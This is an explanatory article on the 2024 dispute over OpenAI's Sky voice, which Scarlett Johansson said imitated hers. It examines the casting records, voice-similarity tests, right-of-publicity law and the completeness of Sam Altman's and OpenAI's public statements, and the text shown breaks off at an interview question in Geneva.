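# The Scarlett Johansson voice dispute and Sam Altman's candor

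## What happened between Scarlett Johansson and OpenAI?

In May 2024 the American actress Scarlett Johansson accused OpenAI, the company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT, of using a voice that sounded like hers after she had turned down an offer to provide one. OpenAI withdrew the voice, called Sky, within a week of the demonstration that had angered Johansson, but it denied imitating her and said the voice belonged to a different actress. Much of the argument since then has been about OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. He had personally asked Johansson to work with the company, tried again days before the demonstration, and then posted the word "her" on the social network X.

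People who argue about the episode often conflate whether OpenAI imitated Johansson with whether Altman was candid. Even if OpenAI did not imitate her, Altman could still have left out important facts. Candor requires volunteering the facts a listener needs to avoid being misled, as well as not lying.

### The people, the film and the product

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit whose stated mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most of what people can do) benefits everyone. It released ChatGPT in late 2022, and Altman became the best-known person in the industry.

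In Spike Jonze's 2013 film *Her*, the Hollywood star Scarlett Johansson voices Samantha, an AI system that an introverted man falls in love with. Altman has called it his favorite film, according to *Scarlett Johansson says she is 'shocked, angered' over new ChatGPT voice* (2024), an NPR report carried by Michigan Public. He also said in a 2023 speech that the film had inspired him and other OpenAI executives, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Behind the Scenes of Scarlett Johansson's Battle With OpenAI* (2024).

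ChatGPT's voice feature lets people talk to the chatbot and hear it answer. OpenAI introduced it in September 2023 with five voices, named Breeze, Cove, Ember, Juniper and Sky. At first only paying subscribers could use it, but in November OpenAI opened it to everyone with the mobile app.

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. Its announcement that day said that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered the board's work (OpenAI, 2023). The directors gave no examples, and their complaint was about what he had told them, not what he had told the public. Within days, with the company in chaos, he was chief executive again. Luca Guadagnino has since turned the story into the film *Artificial*, and *The Reviews Are In* (Dellinger, 2026) briefly retells it. Johansson made her accusation six months after the board had publicly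 questioned Altman's honesty.

### The order of events

Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's blog post *How the voices for ChatGPT were chosen* (2024), published on May 19 and expanded three days later. OpenAI is a party to the dispute, but press reports mostly agree with its dates.

- Mid-August 2023: Altman got in touch with Johansson's agent, Bryan Lourd of Creative Artists Agency, whom he had known for years. This first contact is missing from OpenAI's timeline and comes from people who talked to The Wall Street Journal. Hollywood's actors were then months into a strike, and the studios' use of AI was one of the main issues.

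- September 11, 2023: Altman talked with Johansson and her team about voicing ChatGPT. She declined a week later. OpenAI's version is that the refusal came through her agent, while The Wall Street Journal heard that she told Altman directly. Few people inside OpenAI knew about the approach, and some of those working on the voices did not.

- September 25, 2023: OpenAI launched the five voices. The resemblance did not go entirely unnoticed even then. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) dug out a Washington Post article from the time of the launch, in which the writer thought that Sky "sounds somewhat similar to Scarlett Johansson" and mentioned *Her*.

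- May 10, 2024: Altman tried again. He texted Lourd to ask whether Johansson might reconsider, and wanted to show her something he had been working on. The two sides could not settle on a time to meet.

- May 13, 2024: OpenAI demonstrated GPT-4o, a new model that could hold a spoken conversation in real time, with a more expressive version of Sky as its voice. Grantham-Philips (2024), in *Scarlett Johansson says she's 'shocked, angered and in disbelief' over Sam Altman*, describes the chatbot adding "more drama" to its delivery on request and, in one video, telling a user that he was making it blush. Altman posted "her" the same day. Friends and associates began asking Johansson whether she had taken part, and Lourd phoned Altman, asking for an apology and for the removal of the voice. Altman was incredulous, by The Wall Street Journal's account, and asked whether they really thought that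 it sounded like her. That week OpenAI's chief technology officer, Mira Murati, told NPR that the company had not patterned any ChatGPT voice on Johansson's part in the film.

- May 15, 2024: Johansson's lawyers sent OpenAI a first letter. OpenAI dates its talks with her team from this day.

- May 19, 2024: The lawyers sent a second letter. Just before midnight in California, OpenAI announced on X that it was pausing Sky, and it published the blog post on how it had chosen its voices. On the East Coast it was already Monday morning, which is why some reports give the date as May 20.

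- May 20, 2024: That evening Johansson released her statement. Altman's reply followed, after Axios' *Scarlett Johansson says lawyers got OpenAI to shut down "Her" voice* had already gone online without it.

- May 22, 2024: OpenAI added both of Altman's approaches to its timeline. The same day came The Washington Post's *OpenAI didn't copy Scarlett Johansson's voice for ChatGPT, records show* (2024), with documents and witnesses indicating that OpenAI had hired the Sky actress in June 2023, before Altman contacted Johansson.

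### Johansson's statement

The statement is short, and since later arguments lean on its exact wording it is worth taking one claim at a time.

Johansson began by writing that in September 2023 Altman "wanted to hire me to voice the current ChatGPT 4.0 system". As she remembered it, he thought that she could "bridge the gap between tech companies and creatives" and help the public feel at ease with a "seismic shift" between humans and AI, and that people would find her voice comforting. She did not claim that he had mentioned the film *Her* when he made the offer.

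Johansson refused, "after much consideration and for personal reasons". Nine months later, she said, her friends, her family and the public all noticed how much "the newest system named 'Sky'" sounded like her. When she heard the demonstration, she was "shocked, angered and in disbelief" that Altman "would pursue a voice that sounded so eerily similar to mine" that her closest friends and news outlets could not tell the two apart. Her central accusation is that Altman sought the likeness deliberately, as the word "pursue" implies. As evidence, she cited his "her" post, which she took as a hint that the likeness was intentional.

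Johansson wrote that Altman made contact a second time two days before the demonstration, asking her agent whether she would reconsider, and that "before we could connect, the system was out there". She said she then had no choice but to hire lawyers, who wrote two letters to Altman and OpenAI asking for "the exact process by which they created the 'Sky' voice". She said OpenAI "reluctantly agreed" to take Sky down because of those letters.

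She closed by saying that such questions deserved "absolute clarity" at a time of deepfakes (AI-made imitations of real people's faces and voices), and she called for transparency and legislation to protect individual rights. A bill of that kind, the No Fakes Act, was already before Congress and would forbid digital replicas made without a person's consent. Tennessee had passed its own law protecting people's voices that March.

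Johansson did not claim that OpenAI had trained Sky on recordings of her. Lourd had come closer to that claim when he told Altman on the phone that the tool sounded as if it had been trained on them. She also did not mention the other actress, although OpenAI had announced in a blog post the night before that there was one.

### Altman's reply

Altman responded with a four-sentence statement, which OpenAI sent to news organizations and later placed at the top of its blog post. He denied that Sky's voice was Johansson's and added that "it was never intended to resemble hers". He said OpenAI had cast the actress behind Sky "before any outreach to Ms. Johansson" and had paused the voice "out of respect" for her. The statement ended with a limited apology: "We are sorry to Ms. Johansson that we didn't communicate better."

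Altman's reply addressed the accusation of imitation but little else. He referred to the two approaches only as "outreach", without disputing or explaining them, and did not mention the "her" post. These omissions may bear on his candor even if all four sentences of the reply are true.

### Where the two accounts differ

Both sides say that Altman made Johansson a request, that she refused, and that he asked again shortly before the demonstration. They disagree about what he was asking for.

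Johansson says Altman wanted her to voice the system. OpenAI says he wanted her as "a sixth voice actor for ChatGPT", alongside the five it had already recorded, and in May 2024 as "a future additional voice". The difference matters because if Altman offered her the role of *the* voice of ChatGPT, Sky looks like the substitute he turned to when she declined, whereas if she was to be one of six, Sky would have been there whatever she answered. People close to Altman gave The Wall Street Journal an account similar to OpenAI's, but said he might have wanted her to promote the product instead. These are all the recollections of interested parties. It is also quite possible that Altman, while trying to recruit her, described a bigger role than the one OpenAI later put in its timeline.

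Her phrase "the current ChatGPT 4.0 system" is ambiguous. She may have meant GPT-4o, the model OpenAI showed in May 2024, whose letter "o" (for "omni") is easy to misread as a zero. If so, she was using the name of a 2024 model to describe an offer made eight months before anyone outside OpenAI saw that model. She may equally have meant GPT-4, which ChatGPT's paying customers were already using in 2023. Neither reading shows how large a part Altman had in mind.

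Johansson was wrong to call Sky the newest system. ChatGPT users had been able to choose it since September 25, 2023, almost eight months before OpenAI withdrew it. Her mistake is understandable, because the voice feature had drawn little attention until the demonstration, and the livelier delivery that people compared with Samantha's was new. (Customers did not yet have the GPT-4o voice mode, which OpenAI was promising to some subscribers in the coming weeks.) Since Sky launched in September 2023, OpenAI cannot have sought it out after the second approach failed in May 2024. But it launched only a week after Johansson's first refusal, and how long before that OpenAI had chosen the actress depends on the casting record.

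The two accounts have a minor discrepancy over the timing of the second approach. Johansson said it came two days before the demonstration, while OpenAI dated it to May 10, three days before. OpenAI added that Altman was also letting her team know about the coming launch of GPT-4o, which Johansson did not mention.

Johansson and OpenAI also disagree about why Sky was removed. Johansson credited her lawyers. OpenAI first said on X that it wanted to address "questions about how we chose the voices in ChatGPT", and a day later Altman said it was out of respect for Johansson. The timing supports her account, since her lawyers' first letter arrived on May 15, the second on May 19, and Sky was gone that night. But legal pressure and respect for her wishes could both have played a part.

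### What followed

OpenAI called the withdrawal a pause, but Sky does not seem to have come back. CNBC Africa reported that the improved voice mode offered nine voices when OpenAI released it in September 2024. OpenAI replaced the underlying models in July 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI bets voice will become AI's primary interface with new models* (2026). *ChatGPT Voice*, an OpenAI help page that was current in November 2026, still lists four of the original five voices (Breeze, Cove, Ember and Juniper), but not Sky.

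Accounts of the letters from Johansson's lawyers differ, but they fit together well enough as parts of one demand. Her publicist told NPR that the lawyers asked OpenAI to detail how it had developed the voice. The Wall Street Journal reported that they also asked the company in the first letter to stop using Sky, and CNBC Africa reported that they disputed OpenAI's right to use the voice at all. OpenAI removed Sky, as Johansson wanted, but gave only part of the explanation. Its lawyers answered the first letter by offering the names of the casting directors, but not the actress's name, which the company has said it withholds to protect her privacy.

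Johansson does not appear to have sued. She had been willing to take on a large company before. In 2021 she fought Disney over her pay for *Black Widow* and later settled, and one of the lawyers from that case worked on the OpenAI letters. But in May 2024 The Washington Post described a lawsuit only as a possibility. eWeek's *Scarlett Johansson Joins Hollywood Stars in Blasting AI Giants for 'Theft'*, about a later campaign in which she accused AI companies of taking creative work, still refers to a "legal threat" against OpenAI. TechRadar's *When I heard the released demo, I was shocked, angered*, an August 2026 retrospective, ends its account with the two letters and the removal of Sky. As of December 2026 there is no report of a suit, though a private settlement could easily have gone unnoticed. Without a court case, no judge has made OpenAI hand over its files, so the evidence about where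 Sky came from is limited to what the company chose to share and what reporters learned from the people involved.

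## Was the Sky voice made to imitate Johansson?

People took Johansson's accusation to mean different things. Some thought OpenAI had cloned her voice by feeding recordings of her into the software that generates ChatGPT's speech. Others thought it had hired an actress because she sounded like Johansson. OpenAI says it picked an actress for other reasons and that any resemblance was unplanned.

There is strong evidence that OpenAI did not clone Johansson's voice. Whether it deliberately cast an actress who sounded like her is harder to rule out, because that depends on what a few people had in mind in the spring of 2023, but nobody has produced direct evidence that it did.

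### How OpenAI cast the voices

OpenAI says it began working with independent casting directors and producers in early 2023 to draw up criteria for the voices. These included a voice that "feels timeless" and one that was approachable, warm and rich in tone. The casting team issued a call for talent on May 10, 2023, and received more than 400 submissions in under a week. Applicants recorded themselves reading ChatGPT responses on subjects such as mindfulness, travel plans and the user's day. By the end of May the casting team had a list of 14 actors, which it cut further before presenting its favorites to OpenAI. An internal OpenAI team chose five, who flew to San Francisco in June and July to record.

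That account comes from a company defending itself, but two newspapers saw some of the casting documents. The Washington Post reported that the flier for the casting call sought nonunion actors who sounded between 25 and 45 and had "warm, engaging [and] charismatic" voices. It included no request for an imitation of Johansson. The Wall Street Journal reviewed internal documents with much the same wording, plus a line requesting "Someone you instantly trust and feel a kinship with. Nothing 'put on.'" The last phrase suggests that OpenAI did not want an impression of somebody, although an actress who naturally sounded like Johansson could have met that requirement.

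The Washington Post also interviewed casting directors and the actress's agent, and listened to recordings. It concluded that OpenAI hired the actress in June 2023, about two months before Altman first contacted Johansson's agent. OpenAI told The Wall Street Journal that the actress was in the studio in July. So OpenAI hired the voice of Sky before Johansson said no, though a reader of Johansson's statement could easily assume that it went looking for a replacement afterward.

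According to the agent, the actress said nobody at OpenAI had ever mentioned Johansson or the film *Her* to her. The agent added that the name Sky refers to a cool and airy sound. In a statement sent to The Washington Post through the agent, the actress wrote that the backlash sometimes "feels personal being that it's just my natural voice", and that the people who know her closely had never compared her to Johansson.

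The main witness to who made the decisions is Joanne Jang, who led OpenAI's work on how its models behave and helped with the casting. Jang told The Washington Post that she "kept a tight tent" around the project and made Murati its sole decision-maker. She wanted to protect the artistic choices of the casting office and of a film director OpenAI had hired to help develop ChatGPT's personality. She said Altman was on a world tour for much of the casting and was not intimately involved.

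Murati said she did not know what Johansson sounded like until people began comparing her with Sky, according to NPR's *Voice analysis shows striking similarity between Scarlett Johansson and ChatGPT*. If that is true, Murati, who had the final say, cannot have chosen the voice for its likeness to Johansson's. But the claim is convenient for an executive in the middle of a dispute, and nobody outside OpenAI can check it. It also does not rule out that the people who drew up the shortlist were looking for a voice like Johansson's.

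### Did OpenAI clone Johansson's recordings?

People on social media speculated that OpenAI had built Sky from footage of *Her*, and Johansson's agent, Lourd, at first suspected something similar. The best evidence against this is the first voice test by the actress OpenAI hired. The Washington Post heard brief recordings of the test and found that her natural voice sounded identical to Sky. If she already sounded like that, OpenAI had no need of Johansson's recordings. A laboratory comparison would be better evidence than a reporter's judgment of a few short clips, but a voice cloned from Johansson would be very unlikely to also sound identical to the actress OpenAI had hired.

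Rijul Gupta, who runs DeepMedia, a company that sells deepfake detection, used its software to compare Johansson's real voice with Sky for IT Brew's *Synthetic media expert finds no voice match*. He found no evidence of a match and thought it "very unlikely" that OpenAI had cloned her voice for the demonstration. DeepMedia had trained the software on both real and synthetic voices, which Gupta believes makes it more reliable for comparing a human voice with a synthetic one. He cautioned that no such system is perfect and that only OpenAI knows whether it used Johansson's voice in training.

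His caution matters more to whether Johansson's voice was in the training data at all than to whether Sky was a clone of it. A voice-matching test can detect a copy of one person's voice, but it cannot show whether clips of Johansson were among the large amount of audio used to train a speech model. OpenAI has denied training Sky on her voice, and no outsider has been able to inspect the data. Still, a model trained on Johansson along with many thousands of other speakers would not be a clone of her in the sense that Lourd and the online theorists meant.

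### Did it hire a sound-alike on purpose?

Johansson's word "pursue" could describe deliberately casting an actress who sounded like her, without cloning her voice. The casting record is evidence against this, but it has real gaps.

OpenAI supplied the documents itself, in answer to The Washington Post's questions, so it could choose what to leave out. The technology writer M.G. Siegler, in *'Sky' Speaks!*, thought that the documents and dates made OpenAI's case "for now". He added that a lawsuit would let Johansson's lawyers search emails and texts, and that even a passing private remark about making the voices work as they do in *Her* could ruin the company's defense.

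The actress and her agent are also anonymous, so the public cannot question them. Much of what the agent told the newspaper was secondhand. OpenAI asked its voice actors to sign nondisclosure agreements. It also says it pays them for as long as it uses their voices, which gives the actress a financial reason to want Sky cleared. None of this suggests she is lying. OpenAI's offer to name the casting directors to Johansson's lawyers would have been reckless if the company expected them to contradict its account.

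A bigger problem is that a neutral flier shows only what OpenAI told applicants, not how 400 of them were narrowed to 14 and then five. Someone reviewing the auditions could have liked one because it brought Samantha to mind, and never said so to the actress or put it in writing. Given the influence of *Her* at OpenAI, anyone imagining a pleasant talking computer for the company in 2023 might well have been thinking of the film. The resemblance would then not have been entirely accidental, even if no one planned to copy Johansson. The evidence is consistent with this but does not specifically support it.

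Jang suggested in The Verge's *OpenAI is 'in conversations' with Scarlett Johansson over the ChatGPT voice* that people compare Sky to the assistant they know from the cinema because there are so few convincing female voice assistants. Siri and Alexa, she said, "still sound robotic". After countless hours of listening to Johansson, she thinks Sky sounds nothing like her, although she grants that both voices are breathy and husky.

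Jang said Altman was away for "much of" the casting and not "intimately" involved, which doesn't rule out a remark about Johansson at the start. NPR noted that it is still unknown whether he ever privately told the casting team that she should be an inspiration. He kept his first approach to her secret even from some of the people working on the voices, which makes it a little less likely that he was steering them toward her. But he could have mentioned her to somebody months before he called her agent.

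The casting record also ends in 2023, while the Sky that angered Johansson was the livelier version of May 2024. OpenAI says the voice actors "contributed additional work" toward GPT-4o's new voice capabilities, but its timeline does not date this work or describe the directions the actors received. If they did it after September 2023, Johansson had already turned Altman down, so the order of events that supports OpenAI's defense of the casting would not support a defense of the new delivery.

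Sky had changed so much that people who knew the old voice did not recognize the new one. Murati recalled a woman at the demonstration suggesting that she had missed the connection because the voice now had "so much personality and tonality", according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to pull ChatGPT 'Sky' voice that sounds like Scarlett Johansson* (2024). Some of that personality may have come from prompting rather than from the actress. Jang told The Verge that users could prompt any of the voices to be peppy, measured or sad, and the presenters also prompted the voice during the demonstration.

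The few public details of the earlier design work suggest that it was not modeled on *Her*. Jang wanted ChatGPT to turn down romance gently, and the film director helped write its answer to a user who asks it to be his girlfriend: "consider me a cheerleader, not a participant." Samantha, the assistant in *Her*, does become her user's girlfriend. However, someone at the company either asked for the blushing manner of the May 2024 video or liked it enough to feature it, and the public evidence does not settle whether they were thinking of the film.

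### How alike are the voices?

NPR asked a speech laboratory at Arizona State University to measure the resemblance. The researchers used several AI models built to rate voice similarity to compare audio of Sky from the May 2024 demonstrations with the voices of about 600 professional actresses. Johansson's voice was more similar to Sky than 98% of the other actresses' voices were.

About a dozen of the 600 actresses in the sample, or 2 percent, sounded at least as much like Sky as Johansson did. Anne Hathaway and Keri Russell often scored closer to Sky than Johansson did in the models. Visar Berisha, the computer scientist who led the work, called Sky's and Johansson's voices "similar but likely not identical".

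The researchers also looked at particular features of the voices:

- Pitch: Sky's is slightly higher than Johansson's.

- Breathiness: Johansson is slightly breathier.

- Expressiveness: Sky is more expressive than Johansson is in *Her*, and far more so than she is in ordinary speech.

- Vocal tract: from the sound alone, the researchers estimated the size of throat, mouth and nasal passages that would produce each voice. The two came out with identical tract lengths.

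The vocal tract result is less damning than it sounds, because tract length roughly follows body size and many women have similar ones. The expressiveness result is more interesting, because Sky's lively delivery set off the comparisons with Samantha in May 2024, and Sky was even more expressive than Johansson had been in the role. Delivery cannot fully explain the comparisons, though, since a Washington Post writer had already thought the plainer Sky of September 2023 sounded like Johansson.

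None of these measurements can establish what OpenAI intended. The software would give a voice the same score whether OpenAI chose it for its likeness to Johansson or without thinking of her. A rough calculation shows how easily either could have happened. Suppose half of the 400 applicants were women, and 2% of those women sounded as much like Johansson as Sky does. That makes four women. OpenAI could have picked one of them because she sounded like Johansson, or because it wanted a warm, trustworthy voice and didn't notice the resemblance.

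The 98% figure is still some evidence of deliberate casting, because a search for a sound-alike would be far more likely than luck to produce a close match. But it is weak evidence. NPR commissioned the test because so many listeners had already noticed a likeness, so a high score was to be expected whatever the cause. And a team looking for another Johansson would presumably have wanted a voice closer to hers than to Hathaway's or Russell's.

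A more useful experiment would run the Sky actress's 2023 audition and both versions of Sky through the same models. That could show how much of the resemblance was in her natural voice and how much came with GPT-4o. The Arizona State researchers had only the demonstration audio.

### Why intent matters in law

If OpenAI had sampled Johansson's films, it might have had a copyright problem. A sound-alike instead raises the right of publicity, a person's right to control the commercial use of their identity. The best-known case about voices is *Midler v. Ford Motor Co.* (1988), decided by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California.

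In 1985 Ford's advertising agency, Young & Rubicam, wanted hit songs of the 1970s for a series of car commercials, with the original singers if it could get them. Bette Midler's manager refused. The agency then went to Ula Hedwig, who had sung backup for Midler for ten years. It played her Midler's recording of "Do You Want To Dance" and told her to "sound as much as possible like the Bette Midler record". Many of Hedwig's friends thought Midler was singing in the commercial.

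The judges held that a seller commits a tort (a civil wrong) in California by deliberately imitating a professional singer's distinctive and widely known voice to sell a product. They expressly declined to condemn every imitation. They also counted the agency's request to Midler against it, asking why the defendants had wanted her if her voice was worth nothing to them. They sent the case back for trial. Tom Waits later won $2.6 million from the snack maker Frito-Lay over an imitation of his raspy singing in a Doritos commercial.

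California also has a statute against using a person's voice without consent, but the judges in the Midler case ruled that it didn't cover her claim, because the voice in the commercial was Hedwig's. If Sky's voice is the actress's own, Johansson would face the same objection and would probably have to rely on the judge-made rule, which requires the imitation to be deliberate.

Several commentators saw a close parallel with Midler. Mitch Glazier, who heads the Recording Industry Association of America, told The Washington Post that Johansson might have a strong case. Kristelia García, the law professor interviewed for Georgetown University's *OpenAI v. Scarlett Johansson?*, saw no strong legal argument for OpenAI, especially because it had negotiated with Johansson before creating the voice. But according to the casting record, OpenAI hired its actress before it approached Johansson, and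 no one has reported that it told the actress to imitate her. Young & Rubicam hired a sound-alike after Midler refused, and told the singer to imitate her. García's point would be stronger for the GPT-4o version if OpenAI reworked Sky after Johansson's refusal.

Altman's own conduct would still have been a problem in court. Mark Humphrey, an intellectual property lawyer, told The Washington Post that a jury would probably have to decide whether listeners could identify Sky's voice as Johansson's, and that Altman's approaches to Johansson and his "her" post both counted against OpenAI. If the company never meant Sky to sound like her, he asked, "Why are you reaching out to her two days before?" OpenAI says Altman wanted her as an additional voice. Siegler suggested that Altman may have approached Johansson because he had heard Sky and noticed the likeness. He thought this would probably also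 hurt OpenAI, even though Sky had already been cast.

Lawyers disagree about whether OpenAI could avoid liability by showing that it didn't cast the actress to imitate Johansson. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, said in CNN's *Why OpenAI should fear a Scarlett Johansson lawsuit* that the case might depend on intent. He thought OpenAI had hurt itself by "hinting to everyone that they had just created Samantha from 'Her'". John Bergmayer, of the consumer group Public Knowledge, saw a strong chance of liability even if the actress "just happens to sound like Johansson", given the negotiations and the post.

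Bergmayer's view goes further than the Midler ruling, which is about deliberate imitation. But it makes sense if the wrong lies in the marketing, because a company could create a resemblance unintentionally and then use it to promote a product. On that theory, the "her" post would matter more as a possible misuse of Johansson's identity than as evidence of what the casting team wanted eleven months earlier.

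A current case may test a defense like OpenAI's. In January 2026 David Greene, a former NPR host, sued Google, claiming that the male voice in its NotebookLM podcast tool imitates his. According to Mashable (2026), Google says it based the voice on "a paid professional actor". Google argued that Midler did not apply because a human did the imitating in that case. Judge Charles Breyer of the US District Court for the Northern District of California disagreed, writing in his *Order Granting Motion to Remand* (2026) that the Midler rule rests on voice imitation in general. He was deciding only whether copyright law kept the case in federal court, and he sent it back to state court.

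*Google Must Answer Former NPR Host's AI Voice Claims In Court* (Coats, 2026) reports that a California judge overruled Google's demurrer in October. A demurrer is an argument that a lawsuit should fail even if everything the plaintiff alleges is true, so the court has not yet weighed Google's evidence about its actor.

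## Were the statements by Altman and OpenAI true and complete?

The casting record supports OpenAI's denial that it imitated Johansson, but it does not show that everything the company told the public was accurate or complete. Altman's own public comments on the dispute were a one-word post, a four-sentence statement and a short answer at a conference. OpenAI's other public statements came from the company itself or from two of its staff, Murati and Jang.

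### The "her" post

Altman posted "her" on May 13, 2024, after the GPT-4o demonstration ended, according to The Verge's *ChatGPT will be able to talk to you like Scarlett Johansson*. Johansson took it as a hint that the voice was meant to sound like hers. He may instead have been comparing a computer people can talk to with the one in the film *Her*.

Another post Altman wrote that day fits the comparison with the film. In *GPT-4o*, on his personal blog, he wrote that the new voice mode "feels like AI from the movies" and that he was still a little surprised it was real. He credited this effect to its response times and expressiveness, and didn't mention whose voice it used.

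He had been praising *Her* in similar terms for months. His 2023 remark that the film had inspired OpenAI came in an onstage conversation with Marc Benioff, the chief executive of the software company Salesforce, at its Dreamforce conference. Benioff asked for his favorite science fiction movie. Altman chose *Her*, called its idea of a "conversational language interface" "incredibly prophetic", and said that it had "certainly more than a little bit inspired us", as quoted in BGR's *Sam Altman's lawyers probably wish this video clip of him raving about*. He liked the idea of a personal agent people talk to, and contrasted it with films in which robots shoot at us. In another interview, quoted in Film Stories' *Her*, he said the film got "something deeply right on the interface". None of these remarks is about Johansson's voice.

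Altman's Dreamforce conversation took place one day after he tried to recruit Johansson. By OpenAI's own timeline, he talked with her on September 11, 2023, about voicing ChatGPT. K2 Partnering's *Dreamforce Digest Day 1* (2023) places the Dreamforce conversation on the conference's opening day, and Salesforce had announced that it would follow Benioff's opening keynote. That day was Tuesday, September 12, a date that also appears in Salesforce's *Explore Dreamforce 2023 sessions*. So Altman told a packed auditorium how much the film had inspired his company while its star was still deciding. It is hard to believe that he kept the film and the actress separate in his thoughts. But OpenAI had hired the Sky actress about three months earlier, so his remarks are weak evidence of what the casting team had wanted.

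Altman seems more likely to have meant the post as a comparison with the film than as a hint about Johansson's voice, though he could have been enjoying the resemblance too. He was trying to recruit her that same week, so it would have made little sense to hint in public that he had copied her. His surprise when Lourd phoned to complain, if The Wall Street Journal's sources described it correctly, also suggests that he hadn't intended such a hint.

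Altman did know, unlike almost all of his readers, that he had asked Johansson to be a voice of ChatGPT and had tried again three days earlier. He therefore had more reason than anyone to expect trouble from posting the title of her film. Jones (2024), in *Developers criticize OpenAI for disabling the AI voice for ChatGPT*, wrote that he had fed the speculation about Sky "whether intentionally or not". The post was a single word, which is too little to be true or false. Only Altman can say what he meant by it, and he does not appear to have done so in public.

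### Murati's denials

On the day Altman posted the film's title, his chief technology officer, Murati, played down the connection, telling The Verge that OpenAI had not designed the assistant to sound like Johansson and that the voices had been around for a while. Both claims fit the casting record, although the livelier delivery was new.

Murati went further that week in an NPR interview carried by Michigan Public, saying that the way OpenAI developed the technology "is not based on the movie or a sci-fi story". This seems to conflict with Altman's remark that the film "more than a little bit inspired us", though they can both be true if *Her* influenced how OpenAI wanted people to talk to ChatGPT but not how its engineers built the models. Still, someone who heard only Murati would have underestimated how much the film meant to Altman.

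Murati did not mention Altman's approaches to Johansson in either interview, and she may not have known about them. She gave her fullest account in On With Kara Swisher's *OpenAI CTO Mira Murati on ScarJo Controversy, Sam Altman & Disinfo Fears* (2024), a July podcast episode. She said that she had been making the decisions about the voice, that it was not a high priority, and that Altman contacted Johansson after Murati had selected Sky. She said that she and Altman had not talked about it, which she called unfortunate, and that they "weren't entirely coordinated on this one".

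This matches what Jang told The Washington Post about who was in charge. It also offers an innocent explanation for how one executive could pick a voice while another, without telling her, approached Johansson. But Murati did not say when she learned of the approaches. If she found out after May 13, her early denials were as complete as she could make them. If she already knew, she left out a fact that would have changed how reporters understood her denials.

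### Two versions of the blog post

OpenAI's post of May 19, 2024 was its first detailed public explanation of where Sky came from. A copy of the original text survives on a Windows users' forum, so readers can compare it with the version OpenAI published three days later.

In the original version, OpenAI named Johansson once, to deny that Sky was "an imitation" of her. It then described the casting, the recording sessions and the launch. It did not mention that Altman had spoken to Johansson two weeks before that launch, that she had refused, or that he had tried again in May 2024. It also did not disclose that the company had been in talks with her representatives for four days.

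In the updated version, OpenAI put a note at the top saying that it wanted "to provide additional information about the timeline", including Altman's "initial outreach". The main changes were these:

- The September 11, 2023 conversation and Johansson's refusal a week later now appear between the recording sessions and the launch.

- The May 10, 2024 contact appears too, along with OpenAI's reasons for it.

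- OpenAI acknowledged that it had been "in conversation" with her team since May 15, and said it had paused Sky "out of respect for her concerns".

- Altman's statement of May 20 now stands above the article.

In the revised version, OpenAI kept its denial of imitation and changed little in its account of the casting except to give an exact date for the call for talent. It openly marked the additions, which counts in its favor. But Johansson had already made both approaches public, so the company was only confirming them. The new version still doesn't mention the lawyers' letters, the "her" post or Altman's first contact with Lourd in August 2023.

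OpenAI could reasonably defend leaving Johansson's refusal out of the original article. The article was about how the company chose its five voices, and hers was not one of them. Companies do not usually announce that a celebrity has turned them down, and doing so during a dispute with Johansson's lawyers could have looked like an attack. OpenAI might also have worried about revealing a private conversation without her consent.

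That defense would be stronger if OpenAI had not named her. Its chief executive had twice asked Johansson to voice the same product, and this became plainly relevant once the company told the public that Sky had nothing to do with her. Most readers would have assumed that the company had never dealt with her. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that critics soon pointed to the omission. OpenAI could have kept the details private and still said that it had separately approached Johansson about a different voice.

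Ignorance is not much of an excuse for the company either. Few employees knew about the first approach when it happened, but Altman did. Popular Science's *OpenAI pulls ChatGPT voice that's totally 'not an imitation of Scarlett Johansson'* (2024) quotes Johansson's statement that her lawyers' letters set out "what they [Altman and OpenAI] had done", which probably included the offers. OpenAI published the post under its own name, and it isn't publicly known whether Altman read it first.

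Jang's comment to The Verge the next day, shortly before Johansson spoke out, was similarly incomplete. Platformer's *OpenAI loses its voice* quotes her as saying, "We've been in conversations with ScarJo's team because there seems to be some confusion." The conversations were real, but "confusion" suggests that Johansson's side had only mistaken one actress for another, when her complaint also rested on the fact that Altman had tried to hire her. Jang may not have known that, or may not have felt free to say it.

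### Altman's statement of May 20

Altman's written statement is the most important test of his honesty in the affair because it was considered and issued under his own name. In it, he made two factual claims about the casting and explained why OpenAI had withdrawn the voice.

The first statement, that OpenAI cast the Sky actress "before any outreach" to Johansson, is true on the available evidence. The casting record shows that OpenAI hired the actress about two months before the earliest reported contact with Lourd. Altman knew when he had made his approaches and could easily have checked the hiring date with his staff. The statement counters the suspicion that OpenAI hired a substitute after Johansson refused, but it does not cover the actress's later work for GPT-4o, which may have come after the refusal.

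Altman's claim that Sky's voice "was never intended to resemble hers" concerns other people's intentions. Jang said he was not closely involved in the casting, and Murati said she and Altman had not discussed the choice. If they are right, he did not know firsthand why the team preferred one audition to another and must have relied on what colleagues told him. If he did know firsthand, he was closer to the casting than they have said.

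Relying on colleagues is normal for a chief executive, and Murati had been denying any intended likeness for a week. But "never" is a strong word for a claim based on what others told him. Altman could have said that the people who chose Sky had assured him they weren't looking for a voice like Johansson's. He could also have described his own intentions, which he knew firsthand, and said whether he had noticed a resemblance before the demonstration. The public evidence is consistent with what he wrote but doesn't establish it as firmly as he put it.

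Altman said OpenAI withdrew the voice "out of respect for Ms. Johansson". He was well placed to know the reason, but outsiders can only go by the order of events, which favors Johansson's account that her lawyers' letters forced the decision. OpenAI had kept the voice available for six days after Lourd asked for its removal, so respect may have been one of the reasons, but it evidently wasn't enough at first.

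Embarrassment may have been another reason OpenAI removed Sky. Jones thought the company was reacting to public attention, including a joke on *Saturday Night Live*, since the voice had been available for months without much fuss. Some users were annoyed to lose it, and others wondered why OpenAI had to remove a voice that belonged to someone else. When NPR asked about the decision before Johansson's statement, a spokeswoman would not add to the company's brief announcement. The letters were at least part of the unstated reason. Altman left them out of his statement, though Johansson's had already mentioned them publicly.

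### The question in Geneva

Ten days later, on May 30, 2024, Altman had a chance to supply what the earlier statements had left out. Nicholas Thompson, the chief executive of The Atlantic, interviewed him by video at AI for Good, a United Nations conference in Geneva. Digital Watch's *Keynote interview with Sam Altman (remote) and Nick Thompson (in-person)* (2024) includes a machine-made transcript of the conversation.

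Thompson accepted OpenAI's account that it had chosen five voices before it asked Johansson to be the sixth, but he was puzzled that one of the five already sounded just like her. He said it was almost as if Altman had wanted "six voices, two of which sound just like her", and asked for an explanation.

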